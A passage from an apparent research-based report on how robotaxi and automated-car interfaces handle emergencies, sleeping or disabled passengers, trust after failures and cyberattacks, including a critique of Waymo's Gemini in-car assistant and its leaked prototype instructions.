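| Emergency stop | Nothing; the car stops where it is | Can still work | Can still work | A crash from behind, or a blocked road |
| Live support | Staff, if they have the authority | Can help | Fails | Waiting for an answer |

This table describes what each control could do if engineers designed it well, not how any one company has built it.

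A pullover is the best choice for a passenger who feels sick or wants to end the ride, because the car can leave traffic before it stops. But it depends on the software that may be causing the problem. If Slade had pressed a pullover button in the construction zone, software that had failed to recognise the closure would have had to choose a safe place to stop among the cones, machines and workers.

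An emergency stop needs much less of that software, but whether stopping is safe can change within seconds. Stopping at once in the coned-off lane might have been safest for the couple and any workers ahead. A few seconds earlier, in moving motorway traffic, it could have caused a rear-end crash.

The danger extends to people outside the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped badly or failed to respond to people around them. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in travel lanes in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In 2024, cars that stopped for severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away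 by hand.

Tandon and colleagues argue that a minimal risk manoeuvre can reduce the danger of a collision but create other dangers, because everyone else has to adapt to a stationary car. Their collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an automatic stop prevents a crash. Moving a stopped car can also be dangerous. In one of their cases, an automated vehicle dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit them. Before a car moves to the kerb at a passenger's request, it needs to make sure that nobody is underneath or beside it.

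Live support can correct the software's mistakes only if staff have the authority to act. Fortune (2025) described a ride in which Mike Johns's Waymo kept driving in circles. A support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers but could do little to stop the car. The remote safety driver on Deng's ride, by contrast, could take over and stop the car. A support button that connects passengers to someone who can't intervene may reassure them while leaving them in the same danger.

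It would be sensible to make the pullover button the most prominent control. The car should confirm the press immediately and say how long stopping will take, for example, "Pulling over. The next safe place is about one minute away." Without that reply, a passenger may think the button is broken and try the door. If the car does not begin to pull over when it should, it should connect the passenger to someone who can see the road and order the car to stop.

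An emergency stop should remain available for a fire, or for a car that is plainly driving into danger when no one answers. Requiring the passenger to hold the button for three seconds would prevent accidental stops by children or people leaning on it. But at 100 km/h, the car would travel 83 metres before it started to brake. A cover that the passenger lifts before a single press might be a better safeguard.

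### When the passenger does not answer

Remote staff can also misread the passenger. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a Los Angeles man who fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers and finally called the emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

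Austin recorded 99 calls about unresponsive passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Police and firefighters in the city call them "sleepers". A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but remote staff have only speakers and interior cameras, and company rules often require them to call 911 if the passenger doesn't respond. PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket* reports that staff often cannot tell deep sleep from drunkenness or a medical emergency. Responding crews therefore have to assume it is a medical emergency.

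The response to Kasendar would have been wrong whether he was ill or asleep. If he had been seriously ill, an hour's wait could have killed him. He was only asleep, so the city sent firefighters when he just needed waking. We cannot tell from the number of calls alone how many were unnecessary, because some unresponsive passengers may have been ill.

Calling for help sooner would protect people who are ill but would send more crews to people who are asleep. The car could reduce both errors by learning more about the passenger's condition before it calls. It could start a minute before arrival with a chime and brighter lights, then vibrate the seat and ring the passenger's phone. These signals would wake some people who sleep through a voice, especially if soft music is playing, as it was on Kasendar's ride. A large "I'm OK" button would let a drowsy passenger answer without a conversation.

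If all of this fails, staff should call for help within minutes and tell the crew what they have tried and what the camera shows. If a passenger is slumped over or struggling to breathe, staff should call without finishing the whole sequence. Letting passengers ask at the start of a ride for a wake-up call would also help, since many know they are likely to fall asleep.

### Waymo's new screens and an assistant without driving data

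In July 2026, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* introduced an interface for the Ojai, a vehicle the company designed for ride-hailing. The vehicle's three screens used to show the same picture, but now each screen's content depends on which seats are occupied. For example, a passenger alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other screens may show only the trip's status or the music. A setting called Calm Mode dims the passenger's screen and shows very little trip information.

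Both features should reduce clutter on a routine ride. After a sudden stop, the emergency message would have to override them and appear at full brightness on every occupied seat's screen. Calm Mode also makes it easier to fall asleep, which makes it more important for the car to check on passengers before arrival.

The Ojai also offers Gemini, Google's conversational AI, which passengers activate by pressing an icon. It can adjust the temperature, answer general questions and give information about the journey. It can also pass on a spoken request to pull over, but it does not otherwise control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. Waymo describes the feature as a beta version.

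If the car stops in the middle of a road and the passenger asks Gemini why, Gemini has no data showing whether the cause was a pedestrian, a failed sensor or a police officer. It could truthfully answer, "I don't have information about why the car stopped. I can ask it to pull over, or you can contact Support." A reply such as "The car has probably stopped for traffic" would be a guess and would carry the same risks as any unreliable explanation.

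An earlier version of the assistant shows how hard it is to script such answers in advance. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, wongmjane published more than 1,200 lines of its instructions, which were hidden in the code of Waymo's app in 2025. The instructions were for an unreleased prototype, and Waymo may have rewritten any of them. The assistant has changed in at least one way, since the July version accepts spoken requests to stop, whereas the prototype could not ask the car to stop and had to direct passengers to the pullover button.

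Some of the prototype's rules were sound, such as those requiring it to keep its identity separate from the driving software's and to say when information was missing instead of inventing an answer. It also had a function for calling rider support, so a frightened passenger might not have had to search for an icon.

Other rules could have failed in an emergency. The rules listed "stop" among the phrases for ending a conversation, with a scripted reply explaining which button would close the assistant. A separate rule covered safety concerns, so the model would have had to infer from context which rule applied when a passenger shouted "Stop!" If a passenger asked "How do I get out?", the model had to reply that pulling the door handle once would unlock the door and pulling it again would open it. That answer is helpful at the kerb, but in the middle lane of a busy road it could lead someone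 to step into traffic.

The prototype also had to answer requests to change the car's speed by saying that the driving software was "in full control to ensure a safe and smooth ride". That would have been false during Slade's 20 seconds in the construction zone, when he most needed someone to believe him.

Waymo could make its Gemini assistant more useful, without letting it drive, by giving it read-only access to the driving software's record of the stop. If the record also showed whether staff knew about the problem and when the next update was due, Gemini could answer, "The car stopped for an object in the lane. Staff are checking the cameras." The record would not include a cause if the software had not recognised the problem, as may have happened on Highway 101. If a passenger then told Gemini about cones and police, it should pass that straight to someone who can stop the car, because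 the car would lack that information.

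## How trust changes with experience and after failures

The couple whose Waymo drove through the cones on Highway 101 had good reason to trust the next robotaxi less. Most riders never have a trip like that, so they judge the car by what they heard beforehand and by their own uneventful trips. From those trips, riders learn how the car handles ordinary traffic but almost nothing about how it fails.

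### Before the first ride

People often expect too much of a car they have not tried. Walker and colleagues (2018) asked drivers how much they trusted Level 2 cars before they drove two types on the road, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. Their trust changed a great deal after the drive, and their earlier expectations had tended to be too high. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a UK government evidence review, found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what assistance systems could do.

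An introduction can lower these expectations if it tells people what to do about each limit. For example, "In heavy rain, the car may stop steering, so keep your hands on the wheel" is more useful than "Performance may vary in poor weather", which gives a driver nothing to act on. The introduction should also say that the car sometimes fails where driving looks easy, or drivers may relax in good weather.

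People need to practice using the controls more than they need a description of them. In the takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, people responded a second faster the second time than the first, so a new owner would benefit from making that slower first attempt in a simulator or on an empty road. A robotaxi passenger could press the help button once while the car is parked, hear someone answer, and open the door the way they would in an emergency. This takes under a minute, but regular riders would soon resent having to repeat it.

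Some failures are too dangerous to practise on the road. *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation* (Miller, 2022) proposes letting drivers experience them in virtual reality, perhaps at a car dealership. To test this, one group would train only on routine situations, while the other would also face ice, snow, rocks on the road, false alarms and hazards that the car misses. A month later, both groups would drive through some situations from the training and others that only resemble them.

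The similar situations are the important part of this test because no course can include everything a driver might meet. Miller expects the broader training to improve people's understanding of the system and their driving in both routine and extreme conditions, but the paper is a plan and has no results. As a reason for trying the training, it cites the early days of antilock brakes, when some drivers were so surprised by how the brakes behaved that they accidentally kept them from working and crashed. Training might also make drivers who have survived a dozen simulated emergencies too sure of themselves, which the plan could detect.

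### What the first ride changes

In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 30 people on their first ride in a driverless Pony.ai taxi in Guangzhou. The trip covered about 15 kilometres of city streets in 40 minutes. Trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). The researchers suggest that companies offer discounted or free first rides.

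That would probably win customers, but nothing went wrong on any of these rides, and two experimenters sat in the car with each participant. The ride gave people good reason to think the car could manage an ordinary trip, but no evidence of how it would handle a failed sensor or a closed motorway lane.

The average also hides how much individual riders' trust changed. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 30 first-time riders thought aloud and rated their trust every two minutes. (The two groups match so closely in age and sex that many of the same people may be in both.) Trust went up and down for 16 riders, rose for 11, stayed constant for two and fell for one. Smooth, cautious driving was the most common reason for a rise. Trust fell when the car did something riders did not expect, such as changing lanes for no apparent reason or failing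 to slow on a downhill stretch.

Some of these drops in trust were probably appropriate. One rider lost trust because the car cut across a bus's path at a junction, which may have been a real mistake. Another complained that the car kept to the middle lane too much, which is weak evidence about safety. An interface could help by explaining a puzzling lane change, but it should not try to reassure the first rider about the bus.

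Paying customers report a similar rise in trust. In a J.D. Power survey reported by F&I Magazine, 47 per cent of robotaxi riders said their trust had grown, 51 per cent said it had stayed high and only 2 per cent said they had lost some. These riders had chosen to use a robotaxi, however, so the survey doesn't show how reluctant passengers would react.

### A simple updating model

A small formula helps to show why a single failure can outweigh many good rides:

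new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

Trust is a number from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 after a good ride and 0 after a failure, and the learning rate sets how much one ride changes a person's trust. The rates used here, 0.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure, are invented. The rate is higher after a failure because *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments in which failures changed trust more than successes did.

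If a rider's trust is 0.8 when the vehicle fails, the gap between the outcome (0) and trust is −0.8. Trust changes by 0.4 times that gap, falling by 0.32 to 0.48. For the next good ride (an outcome of 1), the gap is 0.52, and trust rises by 0.1 times that, or about 0.05. Each further good ride adds a little less. Trust is just below 0.8 after nine good rides and reaches 0.82 after the tenth, so someone who rides once a week would need more than two months to regain the lost trust.

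Trust also depends on the order of successes and failures. If a newcomer's trust starts at 0.5, an immediate failure followed by ten good rides leaves it at 0.76. If the same failure comes after the ten good rides, trust ends at 0.50.

The model's most worrying result is that, when failures are rare, people can come to trust a dangerous service as much as a safer one. If one robotaxi service fails dangerously on 1 ride in 1,000 and another on 1 in 100, about 95 per cent of the first service's customers and 61 per cent of the second's will have seen no failure after 50 rides. If they all started with trust of 0.5, these customers will all have the same trust, 0.997, although one service is ten times as dangerous. Riding more will not help most of them tell the two apart. They need information from outside their own experience, such as published crash and incident rates.

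Much is missing from the model:

- **Unnoticed failures.** If a car drifts towards a cyclist while the passenger is reading, the passenger records a good ride.
- **What happened next.** *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* tests whether a failure costs more trust when the task ends badly, and when the person manages it successfully without the automation.
- **Different situations.** A failure at roadworks should lower trust at roadworks far more than on an empty street, but the model has only one number for the whole car.
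- **Other evidence.** News reports, friends and false explanations all affect trust. Kaufman and colleagues' participants rated identical driving lower when the car explained it wrongly.

The model also treats a jerky stop and a near-collision alike. The difference matters a great deal for safety, but it may affect ratings of trust less than expected. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) found that automation errors reduced trust significantly, while people's perception of risk played a smaller part.

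Trust can recover in far fewer than ten rides when researchers measure it for the situation at hand. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), people rated sequences of 20 driving videos. Their trust differed sharply between a video of a failure and the faultless videos immediately before and after it. Viewers seem to have judged each clip largely on its own. Trust may take longer to recover in a passenger who has just been through a failure in a real car.

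### Repeated rides

Few experiments follow people beyond one session. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) followed 50 people in the United States as they watched six eight-minute videos over three days. The videos simulated a commute along a 2.5-kilometre route through Ulm, Germany, in one direction each morning and the other each evening. Coloured overlays marked vehicles, people and signs, and icons showed the software's prediction of whether each pedestrian would cross. The researchers left the software's mistakes in so that viewers could see where it performed poorly.

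| Rating (scale) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 3.83 | – | 4.05 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.94 | – | 1.60 |

All three ratings were significantly higher on the third day than on the first, while workload and situation awareness did not change. Jansen and colleagues conclude that seeing the uncertainty over several days can build trust and make expectations more realistic.

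The first half of that conclusion may partly reflect the effect of six drives without an accident. Everyone saw the overlays, so the study could not show whether trust would have risen as much without them. Testing the second half would require a measure of what the car could actually do, which the study did not have. Trust was also slightly higher in the evenings (3.73 against 3.69 in the mornings), even though some viewers complained that the software mistook lights for signs after dark. Each evening drive came after a morning one, so growing familiarity could explain the difference.

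Average trust rose, but 10 of the 25 people who left written comments said that wrong or flickering overlays undermined their trust. One saw the software label a statue as a person, and another noticed it miss people at a bus stop. They took the quality of the overlays as a sign of how well the car drove, although the researchers had added the overlays to the recordings afterwards. Trust can apparently rise overall while people keep finding reasons to doubt the car. Colley and colleagues' three-day optimisation study also found rising trust, again without failures in the driving.

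Three days are too few to show how trust changes once using the car becomes routine. *Trust in automated driving systems*, a Technical University of Munich note on a research review, says trust depends on the sequence and perceived quality of people's experiences as well as on how long they use the system. A driver may therefore learn less from a month of identical motorway trips than from one afternoon with rain, roadworks and a takeover.

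Experience can also teach drivers bad habits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of a Volvo S90 with a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Drivers using the system were more likely to be looking at and handling something other than the car's controls in the second part of the trial than in the first.

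Drivers also learn how the monitoring works. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, people responded to attention alerts faster as the weeks passed, so fewer alerts escalated, but they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They seem to have learned how long they could look away before getting an alert, which is a different skill from knowing when to intervene. A manufacturer that measured only response times would wrongly conclude that supervision was improving.

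### Apologies, explanations, promises and changed behaviour

After a failure, such as when a robotaxi turns into a closed street and has to reverse out, a company can try to win back trust through what the car tells people or what it does next. The experiments behind this table mostly used robots other than automated vehicles.

| Response | Example | What experiments suggest | What has to be true first |
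|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "Sorry, the car took a wrong turn." | Often helps, especially with an explanation | The car was at fault |
| Explanation | "It missed the closure sign." | Helps more if it is specific | Someone knows the cause |
| Promise | "It won't happen again." | Backfires if the robot fails again | Engineers have fixed and tested the fault |
| Changed behaviour | The car slows at the next closure and turns off in time | Promising, with less evidence | The new behaviour is safer |

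*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this research and lists explaining a failure while apologizing for it among the most effective ways to repair trust. It also cites a study in which people trusted a robot that tried to correct its own failure, even imperfectly, more than one that did nothing. Reversing out promptly may therefore help the robotaxi regain some trust, as an apology would.

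According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring belief in a robot's ability and integrity as failures accumulate. The review in *When Robots Say No* (2025) found mixed results for all three and describes an experiment with repeated failures in which no repair brought trust back to its original level. Trust may not have had time to recover before the next failure.

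Promises are the riskiest of these responses. Both *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* and *WSM-Aware HRI* report that trust falls further after a broken promise than after a failure without one. The updating model can show how strong this effect must be to outweigh the promise's benefit. Suppose a promise raises the rider's trust from 0.48 to 0.65, which cuts the recovery from ten good rides to six. If the car fails again and the learning rate stays at 0.4, trust drops to 0.39, compared with 0.29 for a rider who heard no promise. For the promise to leave the rider with less trust than that, the learning rate for the second failure would have to exceed 0.56, so the rider would have to lose trust over the broken promise as well as the failure itself.

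Even a promise that the company keeps may not restore trust in the vehicle's ability. In preliminary results from *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, which tested an unmanned ground vehicle, promises restored people's belief that the vehicle meant well but not their belief in its ability or integrity, and its overall perceived trustworthiness hardly changed. Believing that a robotaxi means well doesn't help someone decide whether to get back into it, because they need to know whether it can recognise a closed street.

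The explanation that best repairs trust after a failure may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting an integrity problem repaired it least. But *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility worked better than denials, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. A company that tests messages only for their effect on trust might learn to blame the map or the weather, so the cause it gives should come from the investigation of the failure.

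The most useful message may be one that reports a completed repair. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes such a message for a robot that took a parcel to the wrong room. The message attributed the error to a smudge on the cameras and said that a staff member had cleaned the lens. A person can judge whether that remedy fits the fault. The message also promised that the mistake would not happen again, which cleaning the lens cannot guarantee.

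### When trust should stay low

Lower trust after a failure is sometimes appropriate. If the car still cannot recognise a closed street, restoring the rider's trust to 0.8 undoes a useful lesson they learned from the failure. The danger is greatest for a supervising driver, who may be the only protection against the car's next mistake.

Even a sincere assurance that a problem has been fixed can mislead passengers. Waymo could have given one in good faith between the construction-zone errors of April and May 2026, and it would have been wrong.

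Repairing trust can still be justified when people overreact to a failure. With the learning rates used here, trust in a car that succeeds on 90 per cent of rides would hover around 0.69, because each failure counts so heavily. A rider who gives up robotaxis after a harmless wrong turn may end up travelling with a worse driver instead.

The best response in both cases is to tie the loss of trust more closely to the situations the car handles badly. Until engineers have fixed the fault, the message could be, "The car has trouble with street closures. We have stopped using it near roadworks." A supervising driver would instead need to be told to steer through roadworks themselves. After the fix, the company can explain what it changed and how it tested the change, and people can learn the rest from later trips. The company should do the same for software updates even when nothing has gone wrong,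 because a driver's experience with the old version may no longer be a good guide to the new one.

### After a cyberattack

A car can drive well while an attacker controls it. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) had 50 people ride in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi in Coventry, England. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes, in varying order. One ride was normal. In another, an attacker changed the route and the car didn't notify the passenger. In the third, the tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to resume the trip.

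| Average rating (1 to 5) | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks made every rating significantly worse. The ransom demand made people feel less safe than the changed route did, but it did not lower their trust significantly more. Alam and colleagues suggest that once something has violated trust, a more severe attack does little extra damage in the short term.

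People's feelings may not have matched the danger. An attacker who can redirect the car could take a passenger anywhere, while one who has locked a tablet may have no influence over the steering. But the ransom demand on the screen was harder to miss than a change of route. If passengers judge attacks by how visible they are, less visible attacks need a clear warning, such as "The route has changed, and you didn't request it."

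That warning should not depend on the tablet, which an attacker may control. An attacker would find it harder to disable a separate speaker, a call to the passenger's phone and a stop control that works without the main screen all at once. An apology on the hacked screen would not help, because the passenger could not know who wrote it.

The experiment did not measure whether trust recovered or how it could be repaired. Some participants took the normal ride after an attack, which might have hinted at how quickly trust returns, but Alam and colleagues report only averages across all ride orders. Most participants were also under 31 and highly educated. A good ride after an attack shows that the car can drive, but it is poor evidence that the attacker has gone, so passengers would need confirmation that the company had closed the weakness across its fleet.

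### From one vehicle to another

A person who has learned to trust one automated vehicle may carry that trust over to the next. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* (Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having 48 people ride in a simulated car and a small personal vehicle that drives itself along the pavement among pedestrians. Half rode in the car in the morning and the pavement vehicle in the afternoon, and the others did the reverse. Both vehicles highlighted people and traffic signals, announced their decisions aloud and drove cautiously or assertively, depending on the participant's preference.

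The type of vehicle had little or no effect on any aspect of trust. Hunter and colleagues take this to suggest that trust can grow across different vehicles, even when one is unfamiliar. But people may have trusted the two vehicles equally because they were so alike. The voice and graphics worked the same way, and the experimenters said both were 100 per cent reliable. Neither vehicle ever failed, so the experiment cannot show whether distrust also spreads.

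Experience with driver assistance seems to have less effect on trust in driverless vehicles. Among the 20 licensed drivers in the 2024 Guangzhou study, such experience had no detectable effect on trust in the driverless taxi, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group that small.

Transferring trust from a robotaxi to a Level 2 car could be more dangerous than the reverse. Someone who rides to work in a robotaxi all week learns that they can safely ignore the road. If they then hire a Level 2 car for the weekend, and its screen shows the same kind of moving traffic and coloured path, they could keep ignoring the road and die in a crash. The screen should show, before anything else, that they are driving.

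## Riders with disabilities and riders who share a car

An interface that relies on a single sense fails anyone who lacks that sense. A blind robotaxi passenger can't see a coloured line showing the car's path, and a deaf fallback user can't hear a voice telling them to take over. After a car asks the driver to take over, UNECE's rules give it up to four seconds to add a signal the driver can feel, and a deaf driver looking at a tablet could miss the request until then. When people share a car, a message meant for one of them may reach everyone, and one person's decision to stop affects them all.

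### What blind passengers need to hear

For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, researchers took 16 blind and low-vision people out in a people carrier that stood in for an automated vehicle, with a human driver who did not talk to them. Several participants said they already trusted drivers they couldn't see, so a driverless car would be less of a change for them than for sighted people. The paper argues that this trust may be fragile because a passenger can blame the driver for a bad taxi ride but may blame the whole system for an unexplained hard stop in a robotaxi.

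One participant wanted to be able to ask, "what just happened?" A blind passenger usually can't compare the answer with the view outside, as a sighted passenger can, so a false explanation is more likely to go unnoticed.

For *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, 35 people watched three online videos of the same automated ride, each about six minutes long. Twelve of them had visual impairments, ranging from moderate sight loss to blindness. The dashboard showed the same large, high-contrast icons each time, but the amount of sound and speech varied:

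| Version | What passengers heard | Trust (1 to 5) | Situation awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A sound at the start and another at the end | 3.10 | 16.5 |
| Medium | Also sounds for turns, traffic lights and sudden stops, and speech about the route and road closures | 3.97 | 19.7 |
| High | Also speech about two statues and the surroundings at the destination | 3.94 | 21.4 |

These averages combine sighted and visually impaired people, and the gain in trust over the low version did not differ significantly between the two groups. Awareness scores also rose, but no two versions differed significantly. People did score higher for understanding with the high version than with the low one, but according to the paper, people tend to score higher on this questionnaire whenever they receive more information.

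The paper concludes that information beyond the medium level adds mental effort, but the amount of information had no significant effect on workload ratings. Visually impaired people rated their workload at 7.1 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for sighted people.

The low version may have been too sparse for a fair comparison. It is described as giving safety information, but the paper's list of messages puts the sound for a sudden stop under the medium version. If the list is right, passengers with the low version heard nothing when the car braked for a pedestrian, and almost any addition would have helped.

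The high version also combined remarks about statues, which are entertainment, with a description of the destination that told passengers which side was clear for getting out. One blind participant specifically praised that description, while another visually impaired participant wanted to switch off the sightseeing remarks. So although trust was no higher with the high version than with the medium one, blind passengers may still need to know what is outside the door.

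### When touch helps

Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* pointed out that speech doesn't work for people who are both deaf and blind, and that noise can make voice control unreliable. Yet many were wary of vibrations they would have to decode. One objected to a seat that vibrates when a lorry is nearby: "I can't do anything about it." They did rely on touch to find seats and door handles, and some thought a raised map could help at the end of a trip.

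*Light My Way* (Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues, 2025) tested touch cues for leaving the car. The device, PathFinder, attaches to a car door and combines sound and visual cues with a compass needle and five buttons that extend to represent obstacles. Sixteen blind and visually impaired people used it to leave a simulated car and found it less mentally demanding than sound alone. With sound alone, they felt less safe in a city than in the countryside, but with PathFinder they felt safe in both. Touch may work better when leaving the car than during the ride because people can explore the device at their own pace while the car is parked.

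Commercial robotaxis vary in how well they serve blind passengers. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes three levels of spoken detail and on-screen text for spoken trip updates. In Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*, Kevin Chao, a blind rider, calls Waymo "by far the best" of the three services he has used.

Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* describes a test ride in Las Vegas by Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert. No voice told her where to sit or how to begin the ride, and she had no obvious way to find the start button. The only Braille inside was on the emergency call button, and when she tried to read it, the light pressure of her fingers placed a call. Putting the Braille beside the button or requiring a firmer press would have prevented this.

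### A takeover request without sound

Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 miles per hour. When roadworks blocked their lane, drivers had to brake and steer around them without hitting the cars on either side. The takeover request was a picture, a vibration in the seat or both. It gave a plain alert, an instruction about which way to go, or the direction another car was approaching from.

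| Signal | Average time to first reaction | Average time to start steering |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

Drivers began to steer 0.38 seconds sooner with both signals than with the picture alone, a difference of about 10 metres at that speed. When drivers got both signals, the plain alert produced the fastest reactions but also the roughest manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 9.1 metres per second squared. Information about the other car reduced the peak to 7.6. Chu and colleagues suggest using a plain alert when time is short and adding information when there is more time.

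Instructions given by vibration alone worked worst, with drivers taking 2.94 seconds to start steering. The vibration pattern for the left meant "move left" in some drives and "a car is coming up on your left" in others, which call for opposite responses. A production car should use only one meaning.

None of the drivers had reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise, which made no significant difference to their performance, but none of the requests used sound, so they didn't need to hear to notice them. People who have been deaf for years may also scan the road differently from people who have just put in earplugs. The experiment is good evidence that two signals work better than one for adults under 45, but weak evidence about deaf drivers. Each person also had 18 genuine requests in about 45 minutes, far more practice than an owner would get, and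 some had trouble feeling the vibration.

### Three people and a button

Passengers in a shared car can also take cues from each other's reactions. *When Three Share the Ride* (2026) studied 36 people aged 18 to 30, who rode in groups of three in virtual reality. Each group took four ten-minute rides, two in which the car drove itself and two in which one of the three people drove. Some rides were calm and included a routine motorway exit, while others were urgent and included a roadblock and an overturned car. Passengers held down a button whenever they lost trust in the car or driver.

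| Ride | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) | Share of the ride with the button held |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, calm | 3.71 | 5.57% |
| Automated, urgent | 4.10 | 2.51% |
| Manual, calm | 4.54 | 1.55% |
| Manual, urgent | 4.67 | 1.16% |

People trusted the human driver more than the automated car. They held the button longest on the calm automated ride, for an average of 33 seconds, which was significantly longer than on any other ride. The exact figures for manual rides are doubtful because the person driving could not press the button. From the paper's statistics, the researchers seem to have counted drivers as never pressing it, which would make those figures about a third too low. The calm automated ride would still have the highest figure if this were corrected.

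People trusted the car least when the least was happening, but unexplained behaviour may have reduced their trust more than calm conditions did. An overturned car gives everyone an obvious reason for a swerve, and the automated car got past it. On other occasions, people complained that the car was circling without a destination, wasn't using its turn signals or had stopped for no visible reason ("Why did we stop?"). The researchers did not record the car's position, so they could not match each press to what the car was doing.

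Passengers also influenced one another. When one person criticised the car, others often joined in, and some groups discussed whether to press the button. Some people didn't press it because they had given up on the car, not because they trusted it. Nobody took the rides alone for comparison, so the study cannot show how much riding with others raised or lowered trust.

The paper suggests that future cars could combine passengers' button presses to detect when a group is uneasy. Averaging the presses would be a poor choice for safety, because only one passenger may have seen the danger. If that passenger holds the button for 30 seconds and two others do nothing, the average is only ten seconds.

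### One emergency stop with different passengers

In the earlier example of a robotaxi that brakes hard and stops in the middle lane, the passenger might be blind or deaf, or the car might be carrying three strangers.

| Moment | Blind rider | Deaf rider | Three strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes | Hears "Stopping. Please stay in the car with your seat belt on." | Feels the seat vibrate and reads the same words | All get the speech, text and vibration |
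| The car has stopped | Hears the cause and that traffic is passing on both sides | Reads the same information | All get it at the same time |
| Someone needs help | Finds a button by touch and talks to staff | Exchanges text messages with staff on the screen | Each can contact staff from their own seat |
| The car moves to the kerb | Hears "Moving to the kerb." | Feels a vibration and reads the message | All get the message before the car moves |
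| It is safe to get out | Follows a sound to the safe door and hears about obstacles | Follows a light to the safe door and reads about approaching cyclists | Each gets directions that fit their own seat |

The car should give any message that people must act on in both speech and text, including confirmation that it has received a request for help. Vibration can get someone's attention, but the instruction itself needs words. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), every seat has a touchscreen with a "Pull Over" button, but support staff confirm the request over the car's audio. A deaf rider can text the support line but might not know that anyone had responded to the request, so the confirmation should also appear on the screen.

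Directions are harder to word clearly when passengers face each other. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reports that US regulators cleared Zoox in July 2026 to charge for rides in a car with four inward-facing seats, once it has state and local approval. In that car, "Use the right-hand door" would send the two rows to opposite sides. Zoox puts an emergency door handle to the left of each row, so the handles are also on opposite sides. When the car is parked at a kerb, one of them opens a door towards the traffic. A blind rider using that handle would need a warning that works without sight and, if the power has failed, without the screen.

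Safety instructions should go to everyone in the car, but a passenger's request for help and the reply should stay private. Staff could answer on that passenger's screen or phone, in text or through an earphone. Other passengers also don't need to know that someone has asked for extra narration because of a disability.

Any passenger should be able to make the car pull over without the others' consent. If stopping required a majority vote, two riders harassing a third could keep the car moving. One passenger should also be able to trigger an immediate stop in traffic, which puts everyone at risk, because someone who sees smoke can't wait for a vote. Someone could also stop the car to trap another passenger, which is a reason to connect riders to staff at once and to have staff check privately with each rider before the trip continues, without treating silence as agreement.

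### Who is missing from the research

The experiments described here did not test deaf passengers in a robotaxi emergency. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing people, but with signals on the outside of automated vehicles. Older people are also scarce in this research. The visual-impairment study included people up to the age of 74, but their average age was 33. Older passengers are more likely to have lost some sight and some hearing, so a car that offers speech to one group and small text to another could leave them struggling with both.

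None of these studies focused on people with cognitive disabilities, and Chu and colleagues excluded people whose cognitive conditions could affect their sense of touch. A passenger with dementia who is told to stay inside a stopped car might forget the instruction before the car moves again. Repeating one short sentence with a picture might help, but it could also frighten them, and only a test with such passengers would show its effect.

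The research also leaves out children. Zoox makes parents responsible for fastening their children's seat belts, but if the parent falls ill, the child may have to call for help. Researchers would need to find out whether a child can recognise the right button and understand the answer.

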